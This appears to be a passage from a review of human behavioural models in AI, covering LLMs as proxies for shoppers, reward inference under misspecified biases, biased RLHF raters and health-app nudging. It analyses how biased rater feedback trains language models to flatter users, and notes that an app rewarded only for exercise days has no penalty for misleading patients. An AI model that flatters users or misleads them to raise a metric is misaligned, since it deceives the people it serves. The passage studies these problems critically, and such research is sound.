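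Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, looked for this kind of difference in shopping decisions. They worked from a theory of how context affects people, in which a shopper values a product as follows:

value = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price)

Context changes how a shopper weighs quality against price. A shopper in a farm store is likely to see a jar of jam as a treat and give quality more weight relative to price, but the same shopper in a convenience store sees the jam as a staple and focuses more on price.

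A language model could reach the same choices more simply, by adding a fixed bonus to the fancier product whenever the context suggests a treat. Suppose the weight on price is always 1 and the weight on quality is normally 0.15. In the farm store, the shopper's weight on quality rises to 0.25. The model keeps its weight at 0.15 but adds 2 points to the fancy jam. The table shows how much more each values the fancy jam than the standard one.

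| Extra quality of the fancy jam | Extra price | Shopper who reweights quality | Model with a fixed bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $4 | +1, buys fancy | +1, buys fancy |
| 40 | $9 | +1, buys fancy | −1, buys standard |
| 10 | $3 | −0.5, buys standard | +0.5, buys fancy |

In the first row, the shopper and the model make the same choice with the same strength of preference. They would also agree in the convenience store, where both would buy the standard jam. A designer who tested only these products would see no sign of a problem until the shop changed its range or prices.

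Sun and colleagues ran about 140,000 trials in which 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, made choices about 100 products, such as a chef's knife. The prompts contained cues that suggested either a treat, such as paying with a gift card, or a practical purchase, such as replacing something that had run out. Every model chose the premium product more often with a treat cue, and on average the models were more than twice as likely to choose it with a treat cue as with a practical one. People show an effect in the same direction.

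The researchers then varied prices and quality separately to see whether the weights had changed. They could do this for ten of the models, each with five types of cue. In only 26 percent of these combinations did the treat cue make the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts for people. In 12 percent both changes were the opposite of the prediction, and in the rest only one change matched it. If each weight had moved up or down at random, about 25 percent of the combinations would have matched the prediction fully.

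Careless answers don't explain this result, because the models consistently preferred lower prices and higher quality, and their sensitivity to each could be measured precisely. The study's main weakness is that Sun and colleagues didn't give the same questions to people, and instead based the human side of the comparison on a theory and earlier experiments. If the theory is wrong about how context works, the models may be closer to people than they seem.

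Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, found a similar gap with the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, because the prize doubles as the chance halves:

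½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The expected payout of the St. Petersburg game is infinite, but people will pay only a small amount to play. Most of the 28 models that Huang and colleagues tested also made small bids. At the more random of two settings, 26 models bid a finite amount, and the median bid was $10.

The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes its expected value $21. Removing the largest prizes can only make the game worse, so a person should pay no more than before. Yet 26 of the 28 models now bid in line with the expected value, about twice the earlier median. A plausible explanation is that the models repeated a typical human answer when the calculation gave infinity, but used the calculation when it gave a finite number. A designer who had seen only the first game would have predicted the wrong direction of change.

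Asking the models to imagine being human raised the number of human-like response patterns across four variations of the game from 13 to 27 out of 112, but about two thirds of the patterns stayed the same. Huang and colleagues did not run the variations with people either, and relied on earlier research to decide what counted as human-like. Their result for the 20-toss game depends less on that decision, because paying more for a worse game is hard to justify under any theory of how people choose.

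Critics of Centaur make the same distinction. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's responses can't show that a model reaches them by a human-like process. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. These are objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind. A designer who only needs predictions might reasonably ignore them if the predictions held up in new settings.

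Centaur has passed some tests of this kind, including the new cover story and the third option. The specialised model did little better than guessing with three options, so a written mechanism doesn't guarantee success either. But Centaur's tests show only that it can handle those particular changes. A designer who wants to predict how people will respond to a higher price needs a stand-in that has already predicted people's responses to other price changes, because success with a new cover story is little evidence that it weighs prices as people do.

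## Inferring what people want from biased behaviour

Nobody can observe a person's reward function directly, so a designer cannot check an inference about it the way they can check a proxy's predictions against people's choices. If the behavioural model is wrong, the designer will draw wrong conclusions about what people want and see no sign of the error.

Suppose a person can have 1 point after one step or θ points after four, and takes the 1 point. The person's discount factor γ is 0.5, so the early reward is worth 0.5 to them and the later one is worth 0.5⁴ × θ, or 0.0625θ. Their choice shows only that θ is below 8. An observer who assumes a γ of 0.95 compares 0.95 with 0.815θ and concludes that θ is below about 1.17. If θ is really 4, and a γ of 0.95 fits the person's long-run aims, the later reward is worth more than three times as much to them as the early one. An assistant that relied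 on the observer's estimate would steer them away from the later reward.

More observation makes this worse. Suppose the observer initially considers four values of θ equally likely and uses the noisy-rational model with β = 1 to allow for mistakes. The person makes none and takes the early reward every time.

| Value of θ | Probability at the start | After one choice | After three choices |
|---|---|---|---|
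| 0.5 | 25% | 39.7% | 57.0% |
| 1 | 25% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 25% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| 4 (the true value) | 25% | 5.7% | 0.2% |

An observer who knew that γ was 0.5 would have kept all four values at 25 percent, because someone this impatient takes the early reward whichever value is correct. That observer would learn nothing about the values, which is much better than being nearly certain of a false one.

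### The cost of assuming noisy rationality

Chan and colleagues measured this loss for the biases they had written into the Bellman equation. They used simulated people because an experimenter can't choose a real person's bias or find out their true rewards. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions, where each action could lead to either of two states. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which gave 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 steps and calculated the probability of each reward function exactly, so any error came from the behavioural model rather than from approximation.

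They scored the observer by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the observer ends up giving to the true reward function. The score is 0 for an observer who is certain of the true function, and 4.16 for one who has learned nothing and gives all 64 functions the same probability. In the table above, the log loss starts at 1.39 and rises to 2.87 after one choice and 6.40 after three.

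When the observer assumed that people with a systematic bias were noisily rational, its conclusions could be less accurate than the probabilities it started with. The harm from using the wrong model was also much greater than the differences between biases when the observer used the right one. In one grid, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom because a reward at the top is too far away for them to consider. The noisy-rational observer assumes that this person weighed both rewards, and concludes that the bottom one can't be much smaller than the top one.

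In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength got much better results than one who assumed noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong form of myopia helped, such as a low discount factor for someone who had a short planning horizon. In the example above, an observer who guessed a γ of 0.6 would conclude that θ is below 4.6. That limit is too low, but it still allows the true value of 4.

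### How a bias can reveal more than rational choice

Chan and colleagues expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from when the observer had the right model. But every bias they tested except loss aversion had at least one strength at which behaviour revealed more about what the person wanted than rational behaviour did. Strong optimism was the most informative. Their illusion-of-control rule with n = 0.1 came second, but at that setting the person treats all possible outcomes as almost equally likely, which is the opposite of overconfidence.

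An observer can infer a reward from behaviour only if a different reward would have led to different behaviour. Suppose θ is either 4 or 12. A person with a γ of 0.95 waits for the later reward in both cases, so the observer can't tell which value is correct. A person with a γ of 0.5 waits only if θ is 12, so the observer can tell from a single choice. But if θ is either 1 or 4, the observer can tell only from the more patient person's choice. A bias shifts the point at which behaviour changes, which helps the observer only if the shift puts that point between the rewards they are trying to tell apart. Chan and colleagues compared the best strength of each bias with rational choice, so their result doesn't show that a typical amount of bias helps.

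They found the same effect in a driving task. A simulated driver has to merge into a lane with two slower cars. Four possible reward functions differ in how much the driver cares about keeping a target speed. The observer knows how many steps ahead the driver plans.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Similarity of estimated to true reward | Score for driving by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
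| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The observer learned almost nothing from the driver with the longest horizon, scoring close to the log loss of 1.386 that comes from guessing among four reward functions. That driver merges between the two cars whatever its reward function is. Drivers with shorter horizons also merge there if they care little about speed, but leave the road to overtake if they care a lot. An observer who can narrow the four possibilities to a pair has a log loss of 0.693, and one who can only separate a single possibility from the other three averages 0.824. These figures almost exactly match the results for horizons of 3 and 5.

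The last two columns come from a different method, which returns one best estimate of the reward function instead of a set of probabilities. Chan and colleagues started its search from the true answer, so the figures overstate how well the method would do without that help. They still show that a poor estimate can produce decent driving. With a horizon of 7, the estimate's similarity to the true reward was only 0.350, where 1 would mean the same balance of priorities. A car that followed this estimate still scored 0.856, where 1 is the best possible drive.

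This probably explains part of an apparent conflict with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose exact calculation did well for people whose behaviour was biased but not noisy, even though it assumed near-optimal behaviour. They scored the reward earned by acting on the inference, and many wrong reward functions still lead to the right action. Log loss penalises a wrong inference even then, and the penalty grows without limit as the observer becomes more confident in the wrong answer. A designer who will use the inferred rewards only for the task they were inferred from can accept more error than one who wants to know what the person values.

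Noise in a person's choices can also help an observer infer what they want. Suppose one action is worth θ, which is positive, and the other is worth 0. A rational person always takes the first action, so their choices show only that θ is positive. A noisy-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73 percent of the time if θ is 1, 88 percent if θ is 2 and 95 percent if θ is 3, so an observer can infer θ from a long enough record of choices. But doubling β has the same effect as doubling θ, so the observer must already know how the person chooses. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it.

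### Does a nearly correct model give a nearly correct answer?

No designer will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this. They measured the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real policy. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable each action is for the person than under the model, averaged over the actions the person takes. It is 0 when the model is exactly right.

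A discouraging theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, such as steering. For any behavioural model, any set of recorded actions and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour fits the model within that limit but whose true rewards are far from the inferred ones. For that person, the squared error in the inferred rewards is more than half the maximum that the range of possible rewards allows.

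The proof constructs this person around the recorded actions. In Hong and colleagues' example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether high or low numbers are worth more. The observer sees the person pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. θ is actually almost 0, but a person with such a low θ also has a very strong preference for a narrow range of numbers around 1. If the range is narrow enough, this preference hardly changes the person's overall behaviour and the model is almost right, but the only recorded action fell inside that range. Hong and colleagues regard the case as contrived because real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the points where somebody was recording them.

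Their encouraging theorem excludes such people by assuming that policies are strongly log-concave. This means that if one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve has a single peak and bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Under this assumption:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × divergence of the model from the person

With plenty of data, the wrong model fits the person's actions better at the inferred θ than at the true θ. No model fits those actions better than the person's own policy, and the divergence is how much worse the wrong model fits at the true θ. Moving from the true θ to the inferred one therefore can't improve the fit by more than the divergence. Because the curve bends by at least c, an inferred θ far from the true one would require a larger improvement than that.

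The bound is on the squared error, so halving the divergence lowers the limit on the error itself by only about 30 percent. The assumption can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so the curve for "up" has two peaks.

### What the bound says about myopia

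Hong and colleagues also worked out how far the model can diverge from the person when only the discount factor is wrong:

divergence ≤ 2 × A × R × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ( (1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂) )

A is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, γ₁ is the assumed discount factor and γ₂ is the person's actual discount factor. Suppose there are four actions, R is 1, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.95 for a person whose actual factor is 0.9. The limit is then 2 × 4 × 1 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.1) = 80.

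This limit of 80 is too loose to be useful. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the assumed γ is 0.95, the model's values for two actions can differ by at most 2 / (1 − 0.95) = 40. The noisy-rational formula then gives every action a probability of at least about e⁻⁴¹, so the model's divergence from any person is already at most about 41. The limit becomes informative only when the two discount factors are within about 0.017 of each other, and no published estimate of how people discount is nearly that precise. The limit does show that the divergence shrinks to zero as the assumed γ approaches the true one.

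Experiments suggest that the real errors are much smaller. Hong and colleagues simulated people with varying degrees of myopia or overconfidence in three grids, then inferred their rewards with the noisy-rational model. Small divergences between the model and the simulated behaviour led to small errors in the inferred rewards, and the errors grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

Hong and colleagues then studied real human behaviour. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were good pilots would put the pad in the wrong place. The researchers trained a model to imitate the players and used it to stand in for them. They then built the observer's model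 of the player by mixing this imitation with a near-optimal pilot in different proportions. The larger the imitation's share, the smaller the error in the pad's inferred position, and they saw no sign of a nearly correct model producing a large error.

This test is easy in two ways. The observer had to infer only one number, and each improved model contained a larger share of the policy it was supposed to match, so it moved directly towards that policy. A designer who tries to improve a model by adding hyperbolic discounting has no guarantee that the model will move so directly towards the correct policy.

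### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Skalse and Abate reached much more pessimistic conclusions in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They asked which errors a behavioural model can have and still guarantee that the inferred reward function ranks all policies in the right order. The noisy-rational model guarantees this if its noise level is the only error. An observer who assumes a β of 1 for a person whose β is 5 infers rewards that are all five times too large, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

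The noisy-rational model tolerates more error in its assumptions when the observer needs only the best policy and not the whole ranking. It then works as long as the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best one. A myopic person breaks this condition because they favour the wrong action. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

No standard model tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The reason for the discount factor is potential shaping, a way of moving reward between earlier and later steps without changing behaviour:

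new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ (phi) is any function that assigns a number to each state, s is the present state and s′ is the next one. Suppose a person can take 5 points now, or wait one step and then collect a final reward. Under reward function A, waiting is worth 0 points and the final reward is worth 8. Setting Φ to 8 for the waiting state and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.5, adds 4 points to waiting and subtracts 8 from the final reward. This gives reward function B, under which the person enjoys waiting and gets nothing afterwards.

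| Reward function | Value of waiting at γ = 0.5 | Value of waiting at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0 for waiting, 8 afterwards | 4 | 7.6 |
| B: 4 for waiting, 0 afterwards | 4 | 4 |

A person with a γ of 0.5 values waiting at 4 under both reward functions, so they take the 5 points. If this person is noisy-rational, their probability of taking the 5 points is also the same under both. But if 0.95 is the right discount factor for their long-run aims, a person with reward function A should wait and a person with B should not. An observer who wrongly assumes 0.95 sees the same behaviour in both cases and draws the same conclusion, so the observer must be wrong in at least one of them.

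Skalse and Abate (2023) treated two reward functions as either equivalent or not, which left open whether a small error in the discount factor γ might do only a little harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) answers this by measuring the distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when the rankings are unrelated. If the assumed and true discount factors differ at all, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

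Even a difference of 0.001 is enough because Φ can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the person's γ is 0.949 and the waiting state has a Φ of 10,000. Shaping turns A into a reward function that gives 9,490 points for waiting and subtracts 9,992 afterwards. At a γ of 0.949, waiting is still worth 7.59, the same as under A. At 0.95, it is worth −2.4, so the best advice changes from waiting to taking the 5 points.

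The result for transition probabilities applies to overconfidence and has a similar explanation. Suppose two patients believe that a treatment has a 0.9 chance of success when the true chance is 0.6. One values success at 5 and failure at −5, and the other values success at 10 and failure at −50. Both expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so they behave alike. At the true odds, the treatment is worth 1 point to the first patient and −14 to the second.

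A longer work, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), adds that this ambiguity does no harm if the model is correct and the designer uses the inferred rewards only in the environment where the behaviour took place. The same action is best under A and B as long as γ stays at 0.5. But an assistant meant to correct someone's myopia or overconfidence has to change these settings, so the ambiguity can do harm even when its model of the person is perfect.

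### Why both sets of theorems are true

Hong and colleagues found that errors in the inferred reward shrink as the model of human behaviour improves, but Skalse and Abate found that they may not. The theorems are compatible because they cover different sets of possible rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that a few parameters describe the unknown part of the reward function and that exactly one setting of them fits the behaviour best, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward for any step.

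The example at the start of this section has only one unknown, θ. If the person's discount factor γ is 0.9, their choice shows that θ is below 1.37, and an observer who assumes a γ of 0.95 sets this limit 0.2 too low. If γ is 0.94, the correct limit is 1.20 and the error is only 0.04. Potential shaping never causes trouble here because the observer has already assumed that the steps before the reward are worth nothing in themselves. For it to cause trouble when the discount factor is wrong by 0.001, the person would have to gain 9,490 points and then lose 9,992, and a sensible designer would leave such a person off the list.

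Skalse and Abate accept that a shorter list of candidate reward functions can help. For example, they show that their result about the discount factor no longer holds if the person values only a single event. They also point out that the list has to include the true reward function. A designer can't confirm this from behaviour, so the list is one of the assumptions the designer has to supply under Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

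They also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Doubling every reward changes no decision, but it counts as a large error in squared distance. Two reward functions with tiny values and opposite signs count as close, even though they rank all options in opposite orders. The critics also call log-concavity an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues themselves describe the assumption of a unique answer as rather strong, and warn that relying on their bound when log-concavity fails could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone noticing.

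The effect of a wrong γ on a human proxy depends mainly on how much the designer already knows about what the person might want. If a physical therapy app needs to learn only how much a patient values recovery, a γ that is slightly too high will make its estimate slightly too low. If the app must also learn whether the patient enjoys the sessions, dreads them or comes for the company, it can shift reward between the sessions and the recovery, as it can between A and B. A wrong γ can then make the app misidentify why the patient exercises.

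### Options the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts. If the observer's list of options contains only the flashy packet, the observer learns nothing from the purchase, because the shopper would have bought that packet whatever they wanted. If the list contains both, the observer concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

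Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across four grids containing lava, and an observer who inferred from the routes how much the people disliked lava and long walks. The researchers varied which routes the person had considered and which ones the observer thought the person had considered. The table gives the average loss from assuming the wrong set of routes instead of the right one, with 24 tests for each kind of error. A negative loss means the error helped.

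| Did the person consider the best route? | Observer's list of routes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some that the person considered | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes some that the person didn't consider | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both errors | −0.001 |
| No | Includes some that the person didn't consider | 0.228 |
| No | Both errors | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, because the error usually wasn't large enough to change the observer's plan. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the largest being 24.7. In one case, the person had considered only bad routes and picked the least bad, but every route on the observer's list was shorter and crossed less lava than the one the person chose. The observer concluded that the person wanted to walk as far as possible through as much lava as possible, when the person wanted the opposite.

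Freedman and colleagues suggest making the list too long rather than too short, because a list that includes everything the person considered can't produce this reversal as long as the person had at least two different options. But a long list treats every overlooked option as one that the person rejected, as in the peanuts example. The grid example with the myopic walker involves the same mistake, since a reward beyond someone's planning horizon is effectively missing from their list.

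### Adding information from other tasks and settings

Later work tries to reduce the dependence on one assumed model. Because such models are brittle, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour in tasks where the designer knows the rewards. Its method learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without the model of planning used in Shah and colleagues' network. It still relies on people behaving in a new task as they did in the tasks with known rewards.

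Watching someone in several settings can also separate reward functions that look identical in one. Reward functions A and B are indistinguishable when waiting always leads to the final reward. Suppose the designer instead offers a choice between 2 points immediately and one step of waiting with nothing afterwards. A person with reward function A takes the 2 points, and a person with B waits. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that inferred rewards will carry over to new settings, even if the observer can't determine them completely, provided that the transition probabilities in the observed settings are linearly independent. This roughly means that none is a weighted mixture of the others. Even with several settings, an observer who assumes the wrong γ can still misread the behaviour in each of them.

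People's behaviour may also change while the observer is watching. Most methods, including those that allow for biases, assume that a person's policy stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and studies a person who is still finding out what works. For example, a patient might skip physiotherapy sessions in the first week because they doubt the exercises, then attend regularly once their shoulder improves, even though they wanted to recover just as much all along. A model that assumes a fixed policy would average the two periods and understate how much the patient values recovery.

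### Biased raters and the training of language models

Reward inference now matters most in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce high-scoring ones. They usually assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, which is the noisy-rational model applied to the two scores with β = 1. This model accounts for raters' random errors but not for biases they share.

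Suppose an answer that corrects the user is better by 0.5 points than one that flatters them, but raters add 1 point to any answer that agrees with the user. The flattering answer then scores 0.5 points higher, and raters choose it 62 percent of the time. Adding more raters with the same bias makes the estimate of 62 percent more precise but does not remove the bias. Training then makes the error larger. In the standard method, the trained model's probability for each answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(k × score), where k sets how strongly training favours higher-scoring answers. If the two answers were equally likely at first and k is 4, the trained model will flatter the user 88 percent of the time. With unbiased raters, the figure would be 12 percent.

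*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this bias mathematically, describing it as a preference for whatever stance the user has signalled rather than for one side of a debate. Recruiting a politically balanced group of raters would therefore not remove it. The paper conjectures that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about raters working in distress. Their errors do not average out if shared working conditions push many raters in the same direction. The argument uses illustrative numbers, and nobody has yet measured the size of the effect.

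Some patterns of preference don't fit any set of scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of raters who prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different quality stands out in each comparison. It also explains that if half the raters strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones, the comparisons split evenly, as they would if nobody cared about length. The paper cites a proof that comparisons of two answers can't reveal such groups, and that raters have to rank at least three.

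Raters may not have stable preferences to discover, which would be a more basic problem. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly replace the option a person chose with the one they rejected and see whether the person notices. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applies this test to people who rate answers for RLHF, and argues that how a developer asks for a preference may partly create it. If so, even a perfect model of bias would not recover a single true reward function, because the result would depend on how raters were asked.

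Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, assume that a true preference does exist and try to recover it by changing the noise level. Fitting one noise level to all the data can't remove a shared bias, so they set β separately for each comparison:

β = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −k × ( t − D ) ) )

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The constant t is the threshold at which the comparison starts to lose influence, and k sets how sharply that influence falls. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets β = 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets β = 0.02. The language model assesses the rater's choice, not the question, so a rater who resists a question designed to mislead keeps their full influence.

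The researchers tested this on two sets of questions that tend to provoke biased answers, one of 205 and the other of 30,000. They made the biased answer the preferred one in three-quarters of the comparisons. Models trained with the adjusted β chose the unbiased answer more often than those trained in the usual way, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

The adjustment works by letting a minority of raters outweigh the majority. When three quarters of the comparisons favour the biased answer, the reward model will still score the unbiased one higher if β is more than three times as large for the comparisons that favour it. The outcome then depends on the language model used to detect bias. If this detector consistently misclassifies sound choices as biased, the method will amplify its errors. Horter and colleagues could check their detector because their test questions came with an unbiased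 answer, but many comparisons in RLHF don't have one. A rater who prefers the advice with the quickest payoff may be myopic or may have a good reason to want the money soon, and the detector would have to classify the choice without information about what the rater wants.

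## Predicting responses and choosing public policies

A human proxy can predict a person's present behaviour perfectly and still be a poor guide to changing it. Users A and B of the physical therapy app both exercise only in the last two stages before recovery. User A is myopic (γ = 0.6), while user B has a γ of 0.9 but underestimates the chance that a session helps (0.3 instead of 0.6). Both should start exercising four stages before recovery, given their long-run aims.

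The table uses Shin and colleagues' default rewards and gives the farthest stage from recovery at which each would exercise if the app acted every day.

| What the app does | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Makes the future feel closer (γ rises to 0.9 for A and 0.99 for B) | 4 | 2 |
| Gives accurate evidence that sessions work 60 percent of the time | 2 | 4 |
| Convinces the user that sessions work 90 percent of the time | 3 | 6 |
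| Halves the effort of a session | 3 | 3 |

User B would not start from three stages away, however patient B was. B believes each session has a 0.3 chance of advancing one stage, so three stages would require ten sessions on average and 10 points of effort, for a recovery worth 10. Accurate evidence solves B's problem completely but does not help A, who already has the right belief.

Exaggerating the benefits gets user A to start from one stage further away, but it gives A a false belief. Even a promise that every session would work wouldn't get A to start from four stages away. The exaggeration harms user B, who would start from six stages away expecting to need about seven sessions, when the true average is ten. At the true odds, and judged by B's own long-run aims, starting the programme from there is worth −2.4 points.

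Suppose the app mistakes B for a myopic user when B is three stages from recovery. B skips every session, and each skipped day carries a 10 percent chance of quitting for good. After a week of the wrong message, there is a 52 percent chance that B has quit. An app that changed its message after one failure would lose far fewer patients. If easier sessions work as well as full ones, halving the effort is the safest choice for a designer who can't tell the two users apart.

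### What the app learns to send

Shin and colleagues made the app a decision-making program too. It gains 1 point each day the patient exercises and loses 1 each day they don't. It can send messages that raise γ, raise the patient's belief in the exercises, reduce the discomfort of a session or make quitting feel worse.

When patients were far from recovery, the app's best plan for every type was to reduce discomfort or make quitting feel worse. Neither γ nor a probability can rise above 1, so messages about patience or belief stop working beyond a certain distance. Rewards have no such limit in the model, and a patient who enjoys the sessions will do them however far away recovery is.

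When patients were closer to recovery, the best message depended on the type of patient. The app tried to raise γ for myopic and overconfident patients, and belief for underconfident and far-sighted ones. The overconfident patient's belief and the far-sighted patient's γ were already close to 1, which left little room to raise them.

The far-sighted patient's belief was already accurate, so a message that raises it makes it false. Shin and colleagues suggest progress graphs, which need not mislead anyone. But the app's reward counts only days of exercise, so it includes no penalty for misleading patients or for pushing them to exercise when, by their own long-run aims, the effort isn't worth it.

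These plans assume that every message has its maximum effect. With weaker messages, the choice depends on how well each one works. For an underconfident patient at one stage, a message about belief needed at least 75 percent of its maximum effect to change the patient's behaviour, while messages about discomfort or quitting needed nearly all of theirs. Shin and colleagues repeated the analysis with five random sets of default values and report that the main patterns held. But in one set, every patient exercised without any message, so there was no pattern to check.

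### Choosing when the user's type is unknown

When a designer knows nothing about a new user, Ankile and colleagues suggest using the task's behaviour map to choose the first message. The map shows which trait, γ or confidence, makes more difference to what users do, and a message about that trait is more likely to change the new user's behaviour.

Drawing a map for a realistic health programme takes a lot of computation, so Ankile and colleagues looked for simple tasks whose maps have the same shape. They treated two tasks as equivalent if stretching the boundaries on one map could make them match those on the other. For the tasks they studied, they could check this by counting how often behaviour changes along each map's edges.

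They started with three simple grids. In one, the user chooses between a small reward nearby and a large one far away. In another, a short route runs along a cliff and a longer route avoids it. In the last, the user can take a penalty for going straight through a wall or walk around it without one. Of five other tasks from earlier research, four, including the restaurant task, matched the choice between near and far rewards, and one matched the cliff. The matches usually held when the size of the grid or the rewards changed.

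For choices between near and far rewards, the rule is to work on γ first. Ankile and colleagues give the example of skipping today's exercises to save time. The rule is a reasonable first guess for a population, but it would fail with user B, and the evidence for it comes entirely from simulated users.

Nofshin and colleagues designed an app that learns about each user. It models the person as moving along a chain of stages towards a goal, with a chance of slipping back or dropping out after skipping a day. The app can send messages that raise γ or reduce the effort, but each message carries a penalty. They proved that the best plan for any such person divides the chain into up to three stretches. The app sends nothing in the stretch farthest from the goal, because no message there would work or do enough good to outweigh its penalty. It sends messages in the middle stretch and stops in the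 one nearest the goal, because the person carries on unaided.

Conversely, if the best plan for a more complicated person has this form, some simple chain leads to the same plan. This covers people whose motivation grows as they approach the goal, people who might drop out suddenly for any of several reasons, and people on whom messages backfire. The app can therefore use the wrong model of these people and still find the best plan.

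Nofshin and colleagues then tested differences that the proof doesn't cover. They simulated 200 people for each test, gave the app 15 attempts with each person, and compared it with five simpler methods, such as always sending the same message. The table shows average scores on the sixth attempt for some of the tests. Scores closer to zero are better.

| How the person differs from the app's model | App, small difference | Best other method | App, large difference | Best other method |
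|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ varies randomly over time | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| Effort varies randomly over time | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
| Person chooses noisily | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| App measures distance to the goal wrongly | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

The app beat every other method in nine of 12 tests when the differences were small. Its advantage mostly disappeared when they were large, but it did clearly worse than the best alternative only when it mismeasured the distance to the goal. For a physical therapy app, measuring recovery well is therefore more important than knowing γ exactly.

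These tests are easier for the app than real users would be. The person's γ varied around an average that the app could learn, whereas a hyperbolic discounter follows a different rule. Nofshin and colleagues also assume that people know the true chance of progress, which excludes user B. Their app would have to attribute B's skipped sessions to a low γ or a strong dislike of the exercises. The app also learns how strongly each message affects the person, so it might find that messages about the future don't work on B and reduce the effort instead. It couldn't correct B's belief, because it has no message for that.

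### The cigarette tax

A government setting a tax has the same problem as the app, except that it must apply the same tax to everyone. Economists traditionally analysed smoking with the rational addiction model, in which smokers are consistent planners who have already weighed the pleasure of smoking against its future harm to themselves. On this view, a cigarette tax should cover only the harm that smokers do to others. Gruber wrote in *Smoking's 'Internalities'* that, under the traditional model, the best US cigarette tax might be lower than the actual tax in 1995.

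Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, changed one assumption of the rational addiction model by making smokers present-biased. The tax should then also cover "internalities", the harm smokers do to their own future selves. Gruber and Koszegi estimated that this makes the best tax at least $1 a pack higher than in that model. In a separate commentary, Gruber cited their joint work to support a tax of $5 to $10 a pack.

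Evidence that smokers look ahead can't show which tax is right. Researchers had tested predictions about forward-looking behaviour and taken the results as support for rational addiction, but Gruber and Koszegi found that their own model makes the same predictions. As with users A and B, both explanations fit the observations but imply different interventions.

A simplified calculation shows how the tax depends on the size of the bias. Suppose a pack does its smoker future harm worth H, and b is the extra factor by which a quasi-hyperbolic discounter multiplies everything in the future. The smoker buys the pack if

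pleasure > price + b × H

but by their own long-run aims should buy it only if

pleasure > price + H

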